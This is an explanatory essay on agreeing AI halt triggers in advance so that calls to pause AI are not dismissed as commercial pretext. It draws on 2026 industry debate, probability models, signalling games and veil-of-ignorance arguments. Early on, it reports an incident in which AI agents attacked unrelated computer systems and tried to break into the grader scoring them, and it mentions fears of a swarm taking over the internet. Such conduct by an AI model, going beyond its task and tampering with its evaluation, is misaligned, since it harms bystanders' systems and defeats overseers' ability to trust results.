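# Halt triggers agreed in advance as protection against charges of pretext

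## Calls to halt AI and the charge of pretext

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking the companies that build the most capable AI models to slow down. The heads of three competing companies endorsed it the same day. By that night a former White House adviser had publicly asked whether they wanted safety or an advantage, and several commentators raised the same question over the following week. Anthropic had faced the same suspicion in June, when it suggested that the world should have a way to pause AI development. One proposed remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on the conditions under which AI work must stop, while none of them can tell whom a stop would favour. A company that later called for a stop could point to a rule its rivals had accepted instead of asking them to trust its motives.

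### The September essay

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI systems were increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire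 internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees. These evaluators test whether a model or its developer has met a criterion. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, whose progress he thought limited how far the democracies could safely slow down. He also addressed the old objection that nobody knew what to do with the extra time a pause would give. He thought a pause in 2023, when campaigners asked for one, would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to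 learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and he believed that an extra year or two of such work might greatly reduce the risk.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described how quickly other AI executives followed Amodei. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

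The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording. On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California made a firmer request. Their *Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately, in a form that third parties could verify.

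### Who gains from a slowdown

The adviser who responded that night was David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House until March and still chaired the president's council on science and technology. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, Berkowitz quoted him as saying, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means bending public rules to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, and Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks took talk of an exemption as a request for permission to "form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability.

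Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, made a more detailed charge. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two quarters running and was preparing to list its shares. Karpf argued that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic, because Amodei wants governments to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, had just put off OpenAI's own listing for the year, saying that the company had too much safety work to do. A company can have several reasons to delay a listing, but the contrast makes such a delay a doubtful test of an executive's honesty.

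Other writers looked at the finances of the leading companies together. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that a race to build ever larger models at a cost of billions may not make the best sales pitch. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argued more fully that fast improvement had created several problems for the companies, which he called overhangs, and that slower improvement would reduce them. He believed that a concern for safety lay behind Amodei's call, but wrote that the call "also happens to" solve business problems.

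The timing of Anthropic's statements has fed the suspicion. In June the company said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It had confidentially filed to list its shares days earlier, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, and investors had recently valued it at close to a trillion dollars. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. The timing proves little, because Anthropic was raising money in the spring, filing papers by June and courting investors in August, so a warning in almost any month of that period would have fallen close to some financial event. But this also counts against the company, because it had no disinterested moment at which to speak, and waiting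 for a better date would not have helped.

Amodei had already replied to one version of the charge in August, after the investor Gavin Baker complained that his warnings were turning Americans against AI. 吕 (2026) reported the reply in *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Amodei rejected the idea that regulation must concentrate power. He cited California's law SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue below 500 million dollars, and said that Anthropic's proposals set stricter tests for the most advanced models than for the rest. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that Anthropic wants to shut out small challengers. But it does not address the suspicions of Anthropic's nearest rivals, because a slowdown that binds all the leading companies equally still tends to preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it begins.

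In a shorter answer, Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). His statement meets Sacks's demand, at least in words.

### Pacing, halts and triggers

None of these executives had asked for AI development to stop. Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, and Amodei said it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined possible legislation, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Some supporters wanted an even milder measure. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, as saying that he and most of the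 signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than the rate at the time.

A halt goes further than pacing by stopping the training, deployment or operation of some AI systems, either for a time or until a condition is met. It might cover one model or every model above a certain size, and it might stop the training of new models while leaving existing products running. Both pacing and halts raise the same suspicion, because both require a competitor to give up gains based on someone else's judgment of a danger. A halt requires giving up more, so a call for one would, if anything, meet more hostility than critics have already shown toward pacing.

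The charge of pretext is the accusation that the stated reason for a halt hides a commercial or strategic aim. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that is meant to bring about a halt when it is met. The invoking party is the company or state that says a trigger has been met. In September, Amodei offered his own reading of two recent developments. He and his rivals had not agreed beforehand on what such developments would require of them, so he had no agreement to invoke.

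Companies and governments have tried two devices that resemble triggers. An if-then commitment is a promise that "if a model has capability X, we stop until safeguards Y are in place". A company might promise, for instance, that if its model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, it will withhold the model until it can reliably block such requests. The promise includes both a trigger and a condition for ending the halt, and a company can make it alone. A red line is a capability or use that parties agree must not be reached or allowed. Amodei has suggested an international ban on using AI to produce biological weapons, which ABC News described as the agreement he thought most feasible. Such a ban would be a red line between states. A red line works as a trigger for a halt only if the parties have also agreed that crossing it obliges somebody to stop something.

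### Three questions in one charge

A charge of pretext usually combines three questions that have separate answers: whether the person calling for a halt is sincere, whether the danger is real, and whether that person gains from a halt.

Even some of Amodei's critics consider him sincere. Karpf believes that he has a conscience and means what he says, and Thompson takes concern for safety to be his motive. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) assembled evidence from Amodei's past. In a written debate in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and while he had no job in technology, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he was already speaking of an arms race between companies and hoping to make them cooperate. Anthropic's later conduct is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz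 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that in other cases circumstances leave it no choice.

Whether the danger is real depends on the AI systems, so examining Amodei cannot settle it. Alexander appealed to people with less at stake. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future at 10 percent or more. Former employees have given up valuable shares to issue warnings. The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but much weaker evidence that the industry needed to slow down in September 2026, which the researchers were not asked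 about. Alexander also noted that Yann LeCun, one of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, is not worried about extinction and runs an AI company worth three billion dollars. People who discount warnings from those with a financial interest ought to discount reassurances from them too.

The question of gain is the least comfortable one for Amodei, partly because of his own words. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a merit of the plan, since companies are more likely to accept a restraint that does little harm to their business, but a suspicious rival can read it as an admission that his company would gain from the slowdown.

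These answers can combine in any way. A sincere caller can gain, and on Thompson's account this is what happened in September. A self-interested caller can also be right. If a company reports a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model only to embarrass the competitor, the flaw may still be real. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the gain that the caller is lying, or from a lie that there is no danger. Alexander's reply works well against critics who make those inferences. It works less well against Karpf, who complains that a man with real fears has proposed remedies that suit his company, because warnings from 2013 are not evidence of who designed a remedy in 2026 or for whose benefit.

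However, a halt needs the cooperation of competitors, who have to act on what they can observe. They can see what the company calling for a halt would gain from it, but not its motive, and they may lack the access needed to judge the danger. An honest and correct warning can therefore fail to persuade them.

### The argument for agreeing in advance

Alexander's best evidence is that Amodei recorded his fear in 2013, before he founded his company, so he cannot have adopted it to help the company. The case for agreeing on halt triggers in advance applies the same reasoning to rules, and it can be set out in five premises.

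1. Suspicion arises because observers see a call made by a party that gains from it.
2. Criteria that the parties fix before the gains are known cannot have been chosen for the sake of those gains.
3. The criteria settle later cases without much fresh judgment.
4. Observers can trust the reading, meaning the test result or report, that fires the trigger.
5. Rivals accept a trigger that binds them too.

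If all five hold, a halt under an agreed trigger is much less open to the charge of pretext than one that rests on the invoking party's own judgment. This conclusion concerns only suspicion, since rivals could agree in advance on a foolish trigger that is free of pretext but halts the wrong systems.

Premise 1 fits Karpf's complaint closely and Sacks's fairly well, but it does not fit everyone who opposes a slowdown. Thompson accepts that Amodei is sincere, and rejects the proposal because he doubts that people can foresee the future well enough to justify such restraint. No trigger would resolve his objection, because it is not about motives.

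Premise 2 is close to a truism when the gains are unknown, but it is hard to find a time when they are. If companies had written criteria in September 2026, they would have had a fair idea of who was ahead, and each could have pushed for a threshold that a competitor was likely to reach first.

The argument depends most on premise 3. If the criteria are vague, somebody has to decide afresh whether they cover the model in question. By then everyone can see who stands to gain, and the suspicion that the early agreement was supposed to remove comes back. The September endorsements were vague in this way. Berkowitz remarked that the companies had yet to show that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

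Premise 4 is needed because somebody has to apply even exact criteria. Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Constantin reported that Sacks questioned METR's independence, and Karpf compared evaluators who have desks inside Anthropic to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. If these critics are right, a rival could accept a trigger's full wording and still dismiss a report that its conditions had been met.

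Premise 5 concerns whether there will be a trigger at all. According to Axios, the employees who signed the July statement acknowledged that no single company could risk dropping out of the race alone, which seems to favour a joint rule. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is less sure that joint rules are the easier course. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he argued that a promise to pause if others do commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. He would rather see one leading company stop its capability research on its own terms and start again if nobody follows. Sacks, who shares few of Irving's worries, dared the companies to do something similar. A company that stops alone is hard to accuse of pretext because it puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on, and for the same reason few companies are likely to try it.

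## How much a self-interested warning proves

According to Premise 1, a call for a halt arouses suspicion because the company making it gains from the halt. A small probability model can show how much this should matter to a rival who reasons carefully. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

### A call compared with a test

Suppose that the danger is real with probability 10 percent, and that a company which would gain from a halt calls for one. Its rivals think the company equally likely to be honest or opportunist. An honest company calls only if the danger is real, while an opportunist calls whenever it gains. If the danger is real, both kinds of company call. If there is no danger, only the opportunist does. Rivals can therefore hear a call because the danger is real (probability 0.1) or because there is no danger and the company is an opportunist (0.9 × 0.5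 = 0.45). The probability of danger, given the call, is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) ≈ 18 percent.

So the call should raise the rivals' estimate of the probability that the danger is real only from 10 to 18 percent. It should change their opinion of the caller much more. An honest company calls in a tenth of all cases and an opportunist in every case, so the probability that this caller is honest falls from 50 percent to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. Rivals can reach that conclusion without ill will, because when real dangers are rare, most calls from companies that gain from a halt come from opportunists.

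Now replace the call with a test on which all the rivals have agreed. It detects a real danger 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, whoever gains. A correct positive result has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a false one 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so after a positive result the probability of danger is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 67 percent.

The caller's honesty does not affect this second calculation, because an honest company and an opportunist would get the same reading from the same AI system. A rival therefore learns nothing more about the danger by finding out which of them reported it. Statisticians compare pieces of evidence by how many times more likely each is when the danger is real than when it is absent. The call is 2 times as likely, and the test result is 18 times as likely. Rivals would have to be about 94 percent sure of a company's honesty before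 its call was as strong evidence as the test result.

This difference comes from the assumption that the test's result does not depend on who gains. The test's accuracy does not explain it, since the honest company in the model never makes a mistake and is therefore more accurate than the test. If an opportunist could make the test come out positive at will, a positive result would leave the probability of danger at about 17 percent, slightly lower than after the bare call. The assumption also fails if one side wrote the criteria to suit itself.

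Even when the assumption holds, one positive result in three is a false alarm. The 67 percent figure also depends heavily on the starting estimate. A rival who initially puts the danger at 1 percent should raise that to only 15 percent after a positive test, or 2 percent after a call.

### Cheap talk and warnings against interest

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender whose message guides someone else's action, and found that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but reveals nothing when their interests are exactly opposed. Competing AI companies fall somewhere between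 these extremes, because a catastrophe would hurt them all but a halt may help one and hurt another.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. An agreed test brings a warning closer to verifiable disclosure, because a company can no longer invent a danger, though it can still keep quiet about a bad result for its own system.

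Without a test, a company can still be believed when it warns against its own interest. In the probability model, if the caller would lose from a halt, an opportunist stays silent and only an honest company calls. If that honest company errs as often as the test does, its call raises the probability of danger to the same 67 percent. Drawing on earlier work by Calvert, *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) argues similarly that in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

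American courts apply the idea to hearsay, or statements made out of court. A reading for an evidence class at Lewis & Clark Law School explains that such statements usually lack the protection of an oath and cross-examination. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, still admits some statements by people who cannot testify, if the statements ran so strongly against the speaker's financial or legal interest that no reasonable person would have made them without believing them. The rule supports an inference only about what the speaker believed.

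Warnings against interest are also rare. In the model, half of all real dangers would go without a warning, because the opportunist would say nothing. Listeners also have to agree on what the speaker's interest is, and in the case of AI they don't. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) noted in March that executives' alarming statements might be honest, and that they could backfire by encouraging voters to push for regulation. On that view, the warnings go against the companies' interests. Sacks, who suspects the companies of seeking regulation that favours them, would count regulation as a gain for them.

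A record of accurate warnings might make a self-interested warning more credible. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), people become credible by being reliable over time, but they can sometimes gain by exploiting that reputation. A chance to trigger a halt that would hold back every competitor looks like one of those situations.

### Paying a cost and tying one's hands

Scholars of international relations have studied how a state with a reason to deceive others can still make them believe it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two methods. A leader can sink costs by spending immediately, for example on mobilising troops. A leader can also tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader breaks a commitment, such as the anger of voters after a broken public promise. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more. Installment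 costs fall due later whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are like a deposit that the state pays at once but can recover by keeping its word.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) adapted Fearon's games to AI to ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. In their games, only State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. State A sends a signal of size m, and State B then either starts a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by c, or waits. If State B waits, State A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and it leaves State B worse off than war would.

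When State A ties its hands, it incurs the penalty m only if it exploits its advantage. If m is at least as large as V, even an aggressive state gains nothing by breaking its promise, so both types promise restraint and keep their word, and State B has no reason to attack. If m is smaller than V, an aggressive state promises restraint, waits until it is strong and then breaks the promise. In the basic game State B never learns which type it faces, because an aggressive state would rather make the same promise than suffer a war. But if the penalty is large enough, State B doesn't need to know, much as rivals who have agreed on a test in advance don't need to know whether whoever calls a halt is honest.

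Patell and Guest found one exception, in which the promise does reveal State A's type. An aggressive state may fear that it will be worse off if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because State B will catch up. If it fears this more than an early war, and the penalty is at least V + c, it prefers the war to making the promise, so only a restrained state makes the promise.

Sunk costs fail as signals of restraint in these games. Once State A has incurred the cost, it no longer affects A's later choice, so an aggressive state incurs it, waits and exploits its advantage. A larger cost does not help, because an aggressive state gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does, so any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one.

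| Mechanism | When State A pays | Can State A avoid or recover the cost by restraint? | Result in Patell and Guest's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | No reassurance |
| Installment costs | Later | No | No reassurance |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes | Both types hold back if the cost is at least V |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Both types hold back if the penalty is at least V |

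When the games are applied to a halt, the sender is the company calling for one, and V is what it would gain from an unnecessary halt. If a false warning meant forfeiting at least V, even an opportunist would have no reason to give one. The result for sunk costs carries over less well, because a company that truly expects a catastrophe may value a halt more than an opportunist values a commercial lead. A large enough sacrifice could then distinguish the two. Stopping alone, as Sacks dared the companies to do, would be such a sacrifice.

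*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that a credible signal must harm a dishonest sender but need not harm an honest one. A pure tied-hands signal does not harm an honest sender, who never incurs the penalty for breaking its commitment. Most signals that states use to reassure one another do, because a state that cuts its forces exposes itself to third parties even if its intentions are good. A company that stops alone is in a similar position if it has several competitors.

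Experiments give costly signals moderate support. Quek found that sunk, installment and tied-hands costs improved credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both sinking costs and tying hands affected how resolved the members judged a leader to be. The signals' credibility varied with the members' outlook on foreign policy. These members were judging willingness to fight, and Yoder thinks reassurance is harder, partly because the public seldom punishes a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei with more encouraging results for such promises.

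Rapid shifts in power create two further difficulties. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a state, or perhaps a company, that AI has made far richer. Intentions can also change. In Patell and Guest's model, State B waits only if the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from exploitation. If exploitation would be ten times as bad for State B as war, it attacks when that probability exceeds 10 percent. A company's intentions may also shift when its leaders or owners change.

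### Where an advance trigger fits

Tied hands and deposits work only if somebody can show that the sender broke its word. To punish a false warning about AI, an evaluator would have to show that there was no danger, which is hard after a halt has stopped the system that might have caused the harm. A penalty for false warnings therefore needs its own test. When a trigger is agreed in advance, the test comes before the halt, and the result determines whether the halt happens.

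A trigger combines evidence about an AI system, in the form of a test result, with a commitment by the companies that sign it. The commitment binds the signatories if they would be penalised for carrying on after the trigger fires. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, remarks that scholars now usually treat commitment and signalling as alternatives, although international institutions may influence states in both ways. An advance trigger does not have to signal the signatories' good character, since neither the test nor the penalty depends on their character.

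The exact terms of the companies' promises matter. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI and gave a public commitment to test AI models as one example of tying hands. A company that promises only to test a system has not promised to stop if the result is bad, so the promise binds it only loosely.

Patell and Guest cite United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015), on the agreement over Iran's nuclear programme, as a diplomatic precedent for an automatic response. Any party to the agreement could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to comply, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An accusation by an interested party was therefore enough to start the process. A trigger for halting AI that a competitor's accusation could set off would have the same weakness,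 and the competitor's call would still be worth only the 18 percent from the first calculation. The trigger would have to rely on a measurement that does not depend on who gains from a halt.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed the theory of tied hands during the Cold War, advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out a threat. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states have instead avoided tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. With one alarm in three false, companies would have reason to fear being forced to halt unnecessarily.

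### Whether the condition deserves a halt

Even a perfect test shows only that an AI system meets a condition. A rival can accept the result and still deny that the condition justifies a halt. This gap did not appear in the probability model because the test there was assumed to detect the danger itself, whereas most AI companies' thresholds concern what a system can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common proxy for risk, which depends on how likely and how severe a harmful event would be.

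Suppose that a test identifies a capability without error, but that only one in four systems with that capability would cause serious harm if work continued. A positive result then puts the probability of harm at 25 percent. If a halt would prevent the harm entirely, it is justified only when the harm would be more than four times as bad as the halt. At a probability of 67 percent, the threshold falls to one and a half times, and at 18 percent it rises to about five and a half. Someone who thinks the harm would be a hundred times as bad as a halt therefore has reason to stop on a self-interested call alone. Someone who thinks it would be only twice as bad would carry on even after a positive result from the perfect test, so better measurement cannot settle their disagreement.

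Rivals who agree on a trigger decide beforehand, at least for the purpose of the agreement, which capabilities are worth stopping for and which safeguards would make it acceptable to continue. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes capability thresholds in this way, as conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, and suggests using risk estimates to help set them. A party that invokes the trigger then has to show only that a system meets the agreed condition. This requires precise wording, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

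This reply does not work against a company that never signed. The signatories also chose the condition when they knew less, and later research may show that many systems that meet it are safe. A rival that argues this is saying that the signatories, itself included, made a mistake. That is a different charge from pretext, and the rival can support it with evidence. But by then the halt would cost the rival money, so the other signatories have as much reason to doubt its change of mind as it would have had to doubt a competitor's warning.

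## Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

According to premise 2, if rivals agree on halt criteria before they know who will gain, they cannot have chosen the criteria for the sake of the gains. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have studied this idea, usually calling it a veil. They disagree about whether the ignorance has to be real. For AI companies it must be real, because none of them can forget which models it owns.

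### An imagined veil and a real one

The philosopher John Rawls asked readers to imagine people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Behind this veil of ignorance, people cannot favour their own class or talents because they don't know what those are. Rawls argued that they would choose the principles under which the worst-off do best. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the principles that produce the highest average welfare.

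In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Vermeule (2001) treats Rawls's thought experiment as a radical case of a more ordinary device. People who write or apply a real constitution usually know who they are and what they want, but a rule can still keep them from knowing which side will gain more from a decision.

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan relied on uncertainty that people really have. According to Econlib, an economics website, Buchanan's standard example was accident law. People know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will someday cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all of them might agree on who should pay.

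On this theory, people are less certain how a rule will affect them when it covers more cases and lasts longer. An AI company can estimate what a halt would cost it this month, but would struggle to estimate what a rule covering every company's models would cost it over ten years. Kolstad, writing on environmental agreements, quotes Brennan and Buchanan's conclusion that such uncertainty makes agreement "more rather than less likely", because people who can't foresee their own position tend to accept rules that look fair from any position. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* accepts that uncertainty widens the scope for agreement but leaves open whether it is enough to make everyone agree.

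The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international relations. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he described the veil of uncertainty as the result of anything that makes it hard to predict how an institution will affect a party's interests over time. He thought reaching agreement also depended on leadership, which could come from bargaining power, skill at brokering deals or influential ideas.

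Vermeule identifies four main tactics in American constitutional law for deliberately creating the uncertainty, and each has a possible counterpart in a halt trigger.

| Tactic | How it hides who will gain | Possible counterpart in a halt trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectivity | The rule covers only later events | It applies only to models trained after signing |
| Generality | The rule singles nobody out | It applies to any company's models |
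| Durability | The rule lasts into a future nobody can predict | It stays in force for several generations of models |
| Delay | The rule starts only after the near future has passed | It takes effect a year after signing |

Prospectivity and generality are separate safeguards, as Vermeule shows with three imaginary laws. The first imposes death on everyone who steals from now on. The second imposes it on everyone who has already stolen, so legislators could safely pass it once they had checked that their friends were innocent. The third imposes it on "anyone named Vermeule" who steals in future, so everyone knows whom it targets even though it is prospective.

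A trigger can have the same defect without naming anyone. If only one company owns a certain number of chips, a rule for all companies with that many chips applies only to that company. In 1977 the US Supreme Court upheld a law about the papers of a single former president, Richard Nixon, reasoning that he was a "legitimate class of one". Vermeule calls the decision dubious.

Durability is the weakest of the four tactics, in his view, because people care less about the distant future and know more about the near one. Delegates to the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 heard several appeals to the veil. George Mason told them that their descendants would soon be spread through the lowest classes of society, so even selfish delegates should protect the rights of the poor. But the delegates often pursued the immediate interests of their own states, and they settled the main disputes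 partly by open bargaining. An AI company that expects the next two years to decide the race has even less reason to care what a rule will do in its eighth year.

Delaying when a rule takes effect addresses this weakness by keeping the rule from applying in the near future. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election of representatives, so members voting for a raise can't be sure they will still be in office to receive it.

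### When a rival will sign

A small example, in illustrative units, shows how much uncertainty an agreement needs. Two rivals are considering a trigger. If it fires, the halt preserves their order at that moment, which is worth +10 to whoever is ahead and −10 to whoever is behind. It also spares each of them a danger, which is worth +5. Without an agreement each gets 0. A side that puts its chance of being behind at q therefore expects

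10(1 − q) − 10q + 5 = 15 − 20q.

At even odds, each side expects +5 and signs. A side that is 90 percent sure it is behind expects −3 and refuses, even though its rival expects +13. A side breaks even when it puts its chance of being behind at 75 percent, so the two can still agree when they know a good deal about who is winning.

The break-even point depends on how seriously the rivals take the danger. If avoiding the danger were worth only 1, a side would refuse to sign once it was more than 55 percent sure of being behind. If avoiding it were worth more than 10, even a side certain of being behind would sign, so the rivals could agree without any uncertainty about who was behind. Uncertainty therefore helps most when the rivals regard the danger as real but not overwhelming.

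However, a company can be willing to sign without being impartial. A side that is 60 percent sure of being behind still expects to gain 3 units, so it signs. But it also expects to lose 2 units because a halt preserves the order, which gives it a reason to press for criteria that would delay a halt until it had caught up. Premise 2 strictly requires the odds to be close to even. At 60 or 70 percent, a signature proves that a company found the bargain worthwhile but reveals little about how it chose the wording.

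When a halt benefits only the leader, agreement is harder with more rivals, even if none of them knows who will lead. Suppose that five evenly matched companies consider the trigger, and that in a halt the leader would gain 35 and every other company would lose 10. Each company has a 20 percent chance of leading, so it expects to lose 1 on average and refuses. The companies could agree if trailing companies lost sufficiently less, as they might if a halt also protected them from one another.

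Delaying the trigger can help here. Suppose it takes effect only after a year, and there is a 30 percent chance that the order will have reversed by then. The side that is 90 percent sure of being behind today then has a 66 percent chance (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) of being behind when the rule starts. It now expects +1.8 and signs, but the delay leaves a year without protection.

### Deals that share the outcome

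A different way to win over a likely loser is to promise it part of the winnings. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply this to the race between the United States and China for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The two states could agree that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept, because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources can be worth more than a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one state has won, it has no incentive to share, so they can make this deal only while the outcome is in doubt.

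The argument depends on states disliking risk. A state that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent between the two options. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which each extra unit matters less than the one before. The winner of a race will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side values r units at log₁₀(r), so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A side with probability p of winning then values the race at 4p, the same as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units.

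At even odds, the race is worth only 100 guaranteed units to each side, so both would much prefer to split the total equally and get 5,000 each. A 20 percent chance of winning everything is worth only about 6 guaranteed units, far less than the 2,000 in a guaranteed fifth of the total. Both sides would accept an equal split as long as each had between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning.

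Forethought also uses the model to argue against waiting. It defines the surplus as the resources left over once each side has received the least it would accept. The surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side is 90 percent likely to win and 879 when it is 99 percent likely to win. If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will make one side a 90 percent favourite, both sides know that the surplus will fall by more than a third, though neither knows which side the news will favour. From any starting odds, such news reduces the surplus on average, provided that both sides share the same estimates and revise them rationally.

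The side that is ahead may still want to hold out, since it expects its bargaining position to improve. Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer it a larger share for signing early. Because waiting would destroy part of the surplus, an early deal can leave both sides better off.

This reasoning only partly applies to halts. Forethought's deal is valuable because it replaces a gamble with a guaranteed share. The trigger in the previous example guarantees nobody a share. It preserves the companies' order, and whoever is behind ends up at −5 even after counting the danger avoided. A company that dislikes risk may therefore like such a trigger less than the simple average suggests.

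The trigger would come closer to Forethought's deal if the side that was ahead when it fired had to pay 10 to the side that was behind. Each side would end up at +5 in every case, so both would have reason to sign whatever the odds. The payment would also remove the commercial gain that, under premise 1, makes a call for a halt suspicious. But the rivals would have to measure the lead, and each would benefit from appearing to be behind. The likely leader would also prefer a trigger without the payment if it could get one.

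The main danger of early deals is that people bind themselves before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where every citizen received a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, and sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. To reduce such mistakes, Forethought suggests testing whether the parties understand a deal, and capping what anyone can stake, perhaps at 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. It also suggests letting an impartial body void a deal if one party seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known when it signed.

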